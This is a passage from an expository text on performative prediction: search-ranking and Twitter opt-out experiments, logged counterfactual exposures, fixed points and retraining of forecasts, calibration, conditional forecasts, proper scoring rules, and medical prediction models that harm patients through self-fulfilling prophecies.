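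The paper's charts show bootstrap confidence intervals, but their values aren't printed, so the ranges given here are rough estimates. If each of the seven arrangements received an equal share of the searches, the fall from 43% to 24% would have a 95% margin of about plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. Only 3.2% of clicks came from searches with a shopping box, or about 210 for each arrangement, so the 66% could plausibly be between 50% and 77%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same 85 people made all the searches and each person's habits affect hundreds of clicks. On Bing the effect of position looked even larger, but that estimate came from only about 600 searches.

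The effect of moving down one or two places on Google is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general. But the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in British data, which makes the result more credible.

In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore tend to confirm its own choices, even if it had put the second-best result on top. Google's ranking was not arbitrary, though, since the result it had ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they were placed there.

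Each search counts as a separate unit in this experiment, so the estimates assume that a rearranged page doesn't change how a person behaves on later searches. The researchers kept their changes small partly for this reason. An experiment on Bing that featured in the Commission's case had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. A permanent demotion could also have a different effect from an occasional one, because people may click the top result since it has usually been good, and might look further down the page if it stopped being good.

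Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt also sketch how to get from clicks on a search page to a rival's total traffic. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. They take 66% as the loss in first place and use a figure one fifth lower as a cautious average:

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30.

Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. But the 66% includes the effect of adverts, while the case was about demotion and shopping boxes. The figure for those two changes is 53%, which gives about 24%. Both traffic estimates assume that people who miss the link don't reach the site some other way.

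### When users choose for themselves

Many platforms let people switch features off, which seems to give investigators a natural experiment. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested this on four Twitter features: personalised phone notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline, and a filter that removes low-quality notifications. Twitter had already run a randomised trial of each feature, and each study involved millions of users.

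In these trials, the control group never had the feature. The treatment group had it by default, and between 1% and 10% opted out. The researchers got a reliable estimate by dividing the difference between the two groups by the share of the treatment group that kept the feature. They then ignored the control group, as an investigator without a trial would have to, and compared people in the treatment group who kept the feature with those who opted out.

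Suppose notifications add five minutes a week to anyone's time on the platform. Ordinary users spend 40 minutes without them and 45 with them. The 10% who opt out are enthusiasts who spend 80 minutes without them. The treatment group averages 48.5 minutes and the control group 44. Dividing the difference of 4.5 by 0.9, the share of the treatment group that kept notifications, gives the correct effect of 5. Comparing those who kept notifications with those who opted out gives 45 − 80 = −35 minutes, so notifications appear to reduce time on the platform.

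The real comparisons failed in much the same way. In the trials, personalising either kind of notification or the timeline increased the time people spent on Twitter, but the comparisons based on users' own choices implied a decrease. For the quality filter, the outcome was how often people blocked strangers who mentioned them. The comparisons correctly implied that the filter reduced this blocking, but overstated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

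Statistical adjustment didn't solve the problem. Milli and colleagues tried matching, regression and weighting, using up to twelve facts about each account, such as its age, privacy settings and number of followers. After weighting, the two groups looked alike on almost all of these facts by the usual standard. An investigator without the trial would have had good reason to trust the result, but would have got the direction of the effect wrong in three cases out of four.

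One explanation is that heavy users are more likely to find and change their settings. Another is that people opt out when a feature makes the platform worse for them, and then spend more time on it because it has improved. In that case, they choose because of how the feature affects them, which no set of facts about their accounts would include. Milli and colleagues describe a "Catch-22". Platforms give users control because nobody can model their preferences well enough to choose for them, but a study based on those choices is valid only if the investigator can model the reasons for them.

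The study covered only four features on one platform, so it can't prove that such comparisons always fail. The researchers also exempt from their criticism designs such as regression discontinuity, in which a rule sorts people into groups instead of their own preferences. But the errors are large enough that an auditor shouldn't rely on opt-outs without a trial to check them against.

### Logging what the platform could have shown

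Athey and colleagues had earlier proposed logging an item that a partly random algorithm could have shown but didn't. Their proposal relies on chance instead of users' own choices. They call such data *logged counterfactual exposures*.

A hypothetical video platform has 1,000 cooking fans and 1,000 other users. For each user, its algorithm picks two videos and recommends one of them by coin toss. Fans finish a recommended cooking video 60% of the time and any other recommended video 50% of the time. Other users finish them 20% and 10% of the time, so recommending a cooking video instead of another kind raises the completion rate by ten percentage points in both groups. Based on its predictions of users' tastes, the algorithm picks two cooking videos for 800 of the fans and two non-cooking videos for 800 of the other users. For the remaining 200 people in each group, it picks one of each.

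| Users compared | Finished, cooking video shown | Finished, other video shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 56% | 14% | 42 points |
| Mixed pairs only | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The first row mostly reflects who the fans are. In the second row, everyone had one video of each kind in their pair and a coin toss chose between them, so both columns contain the same mix of fans and others. The investigator doesn't need to know who the fans are, or how the algorithm found them. With V for the shown video and Vᴺ for the unshown one, each equal to 1 for cooking and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

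E[Y | V = 1, Vᴺ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, Vᴺ = 1].

The analyst must leave out pairs in which both videos are about cooking or neither is, because they don't allow a comparison between cooking and anything else. If the platform is more likely to show one video in a pair than the other, the analyst weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the platform would show the video it did.

This identifies the effect of the cooking videos that this algorithm recommends. If those videos also tend to be short, the ten points include the effect of their length. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant effect for a platform deciding whether to recommend more such content. It is less useful for predicting what would happen under an algorithm that picks long cooking videos. The estimate also leaves out the 1,600 people with matching pairs, who might react differently.

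An investigator could still use this result to calculate a lower bound on performative power. If the platform always chose the cooking video from a mixed pair, 200 of the 2,000 users would see a different video, and each would become ten percentage points more likely to finish it. The average change across all users would be one percentage point, provided that users don't affect one another.

The platform has to supply the features of both items, the outcome, and the relative probability of showing each item. If it doesn't record probabilities, it can log several draws from its algorithm or rerun the algorithm later. The draws must come from the same random process that chose the real item, which rules out a runner-up chosen by a fixed rule or output from a newer version of the model. Athey and colleagues suggest checking, for example, that among users for whom 30% of the draws are cooking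 videos, about 30% actually received one. An outside investigator could run this check without seeing the algorithm.

Reruns are easier with chatbots than with most recommendation systems, because providers often keep old models available. Someone who builds an app on a commercial language model can request two responses to each question, show one at random and log both. This roughly doubles the cost of the model but doesn't need the provider's cooperation. So far the evidence for the method is proofs and a worked linear example. No one has tested it on a real platform against a randomised trial like Twitter's.

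### What each design requires from the platform

| Design | Data the outsider needs | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Clicks from volunteers, nothing from the platform | Effect of reordering or hiding what is already on the page |
| Cut-off between ranked items | Ranking scores, positions and clicks | Effect of position when scores are nearly equal |
| Users who opt out | Settings, account facts and outcomes | No reliable estimate in the Twitter studies |
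| Platform's own trial | Group assignment, opt-outs and outcomes | Effect of the feature that the platform chose to test |
| Repeated interaction | Each user's recommendations and viewing over several weeks | Effect of recommendations, if users' memories are short enough |
| Logged counterfactual exposures | Shown and unshown items, relative probabilities and outcomes | Effect of a type of content as the algorithm supplies it |

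The extension is the only design in the table that a platform can't block by withholding its records. It works because a search page passes through the user's browser before she sees it. An extension can't add results that the search engine never sent or change decisions that the platform makes on its own computers. A borrower's browser could hide a loan offer at 14%, but it couldn't get her the loan at 6%. An outsider who wants to know whether a lender's scores cause defaults therefore needs the lender's records, or a regulator with the authority to demand them.

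## Accurate prediction without knowledge of the effect

A forecaster who cannot measure how forecasts affect outcomes may still be able to publish forecasts that come true. This was the economists' reply to Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

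Suppose a candidate would win 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast of p per cent, some of her supporters stay at home because she looks safe, and her share becomes

R(p) = 58 − 0.25(p − 50).

If a pollster publishes the private estimate of 58%, the candidate will win 56%. If the pollster publishes 56.4% instead, the forecast will be right, because 58 − 0.25 × 6.4 = 56.4. That forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the response R(p) equals p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a fixed point must exist if R is continuous. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(100) can't be above 100, so an unbroken curve between them must meet the line where the result equals the forecast.

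If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70%, and tutoring raises the chance from 60% to 80%. Any prediction below 70% leads to a graduation rate of 80%, and any other prediction leads to 60%, so no prediction is correct. A jump can also create several fixed points. Suppose a lender charges 14% interest to applicants with a predicted default risk above 12%, and 6% to everyone else. If an applicant would default 10% of the time at the low rate and 16% at the high rate, then predictions of 10% and 16% are both correct.

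Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction can also fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even a correct forecast leaves its own influence unknown, since the candidate might have been heading for 56.4% anyway.

### Retraining until predictions come true

If the same election were repeated many times, the pollster could find 56.4% without knowing the 0.25 in the formula. After publishing 58% and seeing 56%, the pollster publishes 56% and sees 56.5%, then publishes 56.5% and sees about 56.4%. Each error is a quarter the size of the one before. Elections don't repeat like this, but a lender makes new loans every year and can refit its model to the latest results.

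Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t)).

They prove that retraining converges to a single performatively stable predictor, which this step leaves unchanged, if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the deployed parameters. The slope of the loss function with respect to θ changes by at least γ for each unit of change in θ, and by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in a data point. Changing the deployed predictor by one unit therefore shifts the data by at most ε and the slope by at most εβ, which moves the best-fitting predictor by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, every round brings the predictor closer to the stable one. For the coins with a feature, ε is 0.2 and both γ and β are 2, so the ratio is 0.2, and θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 on its way to 0.25.

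Retraining can alternate between predictions forever when a condition fails. The school that predicts 60% will see 80%, predict 80% the next year, see 60%, and return to its first prediction. Even a tiny performative effect can cause this if the loss function has no curvature. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is proportional to yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ for a small positive ε. If θ is 1, the outcome is slightly positive, so the best fit is θ = −1. The outcome then becomes slightly negative, and the best fit is θ = 1 again.

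The lender can retrain without knowing ε, but it can't be sure in advance that retraining will converge. It can check whether the model changes less each time, though. The early rounds also provide evidence about the effect. When the pollster lowered the forecast from 58% to 56%, the candidate's share rose by 0.5 points. If nothing else changed, dividing 0.5 by −2 gives the true response, −0.25. Once the forecast settles, later rounds add no more variation of this kind.

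### Stable but far from optimal

The stable predictor is close to the optimal one when the effect is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the coins, the bound on the distance is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. The stable predictor's loss is 0.188, slightly above the optimal 0.183.

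When predictions strongly affect outcomes, retraining can converge to the worst predictor available. Suppose radio stations play a song more often if a forecaster expects a hit, so a song with forecast p becomes a hit with probability 0.05 + 0.9p.

| Forecast | Songs that become hits | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

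A forecaster who starts at 0% sees that 5% of songs become hits and raises the forecast to 5%, then to 9.5%, and eventually reaches 50%. The convergence condition holds, since ε is 0.9 and γ/β is 1. Yet every round of retraining increases the loss, and a forecast of 50% has the highest loss of any forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at a stable point never contradict the model. A forecaster who predicts 50% and sees half of all songs become hits has no reason to suspect that another forecast would do better.

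Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same low loss, although the first makes nearly every song fail and the second makes nearly every song succeed. Even a forecaster who succeeded in finding an optimal predictor would need some other reason to choose between them.

### Calibrated predictions for any response

Convergence of retraining depends on people responding smoothly to predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes that requirement for predictions that affect outcomes but not features. The probability of the outcome can depend on the features x and the prediction p in any way, even with jumps, and the forecaster doesn't know how.

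The aim is calibration, which means for example that 70% of the people given a prediction of 70% have the outcome. Multicalibration asks for this within many groups as well. More generally, the forecaster chooses a collection C of tests c(x, p), with values between −1 and 1, and wants

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ τ for every c in C,

where τ (tau) is a small tolerance and y is the outcome under the predictions actually issued. If C contains only the constant 1, the average prediction must match the average outcome, which is the sense in which Simon and his contemporaries wanted forecasts to be correct. A test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys requires the same among girls.

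Perdomo uses an existing type of algorithm that corrects itself after every person:

1. For a new person and each possible prediction, add up the algorithm's past errors, giving more weight to similar people and similar predictions.
2. Issue the prediction at which this sum is zero. If there is none, issue 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the past errors.
3. After n people, save the n predictors used along the way, and pick one of them at random for each later person.

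These algorithms meet their guarantee even if an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. They therefore also work when people merely react to predictions, and nobody has to know how they react. Perdomo proves that the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if predictions had no effect. For a finite collection of tests that vary continuously with the prediction, one version achieves

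τ = √(|C|/n) + 4√(ln(|C|/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ. With 100 tests, a million people and δ = 0.05, τ is about 0.02. That is less impressive for small groups, because the test multiplies a group's error by its share of the population. In a group that makes up a tenth of the population, predictions could still be wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

In the school example, this method would predict just below 70% about half the time and just above 70% the rest of the time. The pupils with the lower predictions get tutoring and 80% of them graduate, while 60% of the others graduate, so the average is 70%. The predictions are therefore right on average, although no fixed prediction could be. But 80% of the pupils given a prediction of 69.9% graduate, so the predictions are calibrated only for tests that treat 69.9% and 70.1% as nearly the same.

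Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be undesirable. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but has a squared loss of about 0.25, the highest possible here. Forecasting 0% or 100% would give a loss of only 0.01. This happens because calibration leads to stability. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes a suitable set of tests is also performatively stable, to within 2τ. Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictors can avoid this problem because their method models how outcomes respond to every possible prediction, including those it doesn't recommend.

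If the school had enough tutors, it would do better to ignore calibration and predict 0% for everyone. Those predictions would be very inaccurate, but every pupil would get tutoring, and 80% would graduate instead of 70%. The calibrated forecaster could discover this from its own log, because chance decided which pupils fell just below 70%. The 20-point gap in graduation rates between those pupils and the ones just above 70% is therefore an experimental estimate of the effect of tutoring.

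### A forecast for each possible action

A predictor can also avoid this problem by forecasting what will happen under each action that people might take in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. Suppose a government introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and that there will be many infections if and only if there is no distancing. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and few infections, and a forecast of 10% leads to no distancing and many infections, so no single number is correct, as in the school example.

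The forecaster can instead announce that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. The government chooses distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast is correct. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects a future temperature for each of several emissions scenarios.

This works if the action carries the whole influence of the forecast. Write F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome. The outcome given the action is *forecast-invariant* if

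P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues prove that every system that fits a causal graph has a correct forecast of Y given A if and only if the graph implies that F carries no further information about Y once A is known. The condition fails if the forecast frightens people into staying at home, whatever the government does. The forecaster could then add people's own behaviour to the list of actions. The condition can also fail if something hidden influences both the action and the outcome. For example, a loan officer who charges 14% to an applicant with an excellent forecast has probably noticed a problem that the forecaster missed. The forecast then still carries information about repayment among people who pay the same rate.

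A lender's conditional forecast might be that an applicant will default with probability 10% at 6% interest and 16% at 14% interest. If the score affects her only through the interest rate, the difference between those probabilities is the performative effect. The forecaster can therefore avoid searching for a fixed point only by knowing how the interest rate affects default. Boeken and colleagues state that a decision-maker who uses such a forecast to choose an action needs it to describe the action's causal effect.

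Half of the forecast also goes unchecked, because after the government introduces distancing, nobody learns whether infections would have soared without it. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the actions that can occur, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that cannot. If every action has some chance of occurring whatever the forecast, and the outcome is forecast-invariant, a single round of retraining with a correctly specified model produces a correct and stable forecast. This result requires variation in the actions, similar to the overlap that ordinary lending records lack.

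### Paying for honest forecasts

A forecaster who knows the truth may still have a reason to hide it. A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome, and it is *proper* if telling the truth maximises the expected score. The Brier score, which penalises squared error, is proper when forecasts don't affect events.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an older example in which this fails. In medical terms, suppose a new drug cures 50% of patients, an old one cures 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital chooses the new drug, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the new drug cures only 20%, the hospital chooses the old one, and the expected error falls to about 0.19 because the old drug's results are easier to predict. The hospital never uses the new drug, so nobody finds out that the claim was false.

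They prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even if the outcome is forecast-invariant. The proof uses a decision-maker that reacts awkwardly to forecasts, such as a hospital that will use the old drug only if the forecast for it is exactly 26%. If the true probability is 25%, forecasting 26% adds just 0.0001 to the expected squared error and leads the hospital to use the more predictable drug. The forecast with the best expected score is then wrong even about the drug that patients receive. Under a mild technical condition, the theorem applies to any scoring rule that makes some outcomes easier to predict than others.

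If the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best in the forecast, one remedy is to pay the forecaster according to the decision-maker's benefit. With a payment of 1 for each cure, an honest forecaster expects 0.5, and one who dishonestly favours the old drug expects 0.25. But a forecaster who claimed that the new drug cures 90% would also expect 0.5. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy, for instance 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The honest forecaster then expects 0.65, the one who exaggerates expects 0.62, and the one who favours the old drug expects 0.41. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in benefit between the drugs, so the hospital must know a lower limit on that difference in advance.

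The other remedy removes the reward for choosing predictable actions. If f is the forecast and p the true probability, the expected squared error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (f − p)² is the forecaster's fault. The hospital doesn't know p, but with n patients on a drug, of whom a share p̂ recover, it can estimate this part without bias as

(f − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

If 30 of 100 patients recover after a forecast of 25%, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0021 = 0.0004. This method requires that an observationally correct forecast exists, but it doesn't require forecast-invariance. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards the old drug, but is still not penalised for a false claim about a drug that nobody receives. To penalise such claims, the hospital would have to use both drugs at least some of the time.

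Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Their theory also assumes a discrete set of actions, so it would cover a lender that chooses between two interest rates but not one that can set any rate.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, its ability to give higher scores to people who have the outcome than to people who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, with ties counting as half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep or even improve its AUC after deployment while it harms patients.

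In their example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it. The numbers below are invented.

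| Six-month survival | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60% | 40% |
| After the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% |

If the two groups are equally large, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients with poor predictions now die sooner. Out of every 1,000 patients, 100 more die within six months. The example is hypothetical, but doctors use some scores this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment.

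A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose that before a model was introduced, nobody received a preventive drug, and 40% of a high-risk group and 20% of an equally large low-risk group had heart attacks. If the model leads doctors to treat the high-risk group and that group's rate falls to 25%, the AUC drops from 0.62 to 0.54. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it had prevented heart attacks.

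Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the cancer example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients whose survival rate is now 20%. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, in every group, either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. Their proof covers a simple case with two groups of patients, where the old policy treated either everyone or no one. Good calibration at both times is thus a sign that the model did not change outcomes.

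Retraining the model would stop this alarm without helping any patients. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would continue to withhold treatment, and 20% of these patients would survive. The model would then be calibrated and stable, with an AUC of 0.71. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a rule can also remain in use after the facts that justified it have changed. A hospital might deny patients a machine that oxygenates their blood if their predicted survival is below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital's data would not show it, because none of these patients would receive the treatment.

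In their simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues can tell whether a model did harm from three facts: whether the predicted outcome is desirable, whether the old policy treated everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC shows which way that group's outcomes moved. The method compares successive deployments, so another change in care at the same time could make the result wrong. They suggest using it only to judge models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation.

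Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance. They instead recommend a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers have access to the model, then compares outcomes between their patients and those of the other caregivers. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be 40% among patients whose doctors used the model and 50% among the others, regardless of how accurate the model's predictions were.
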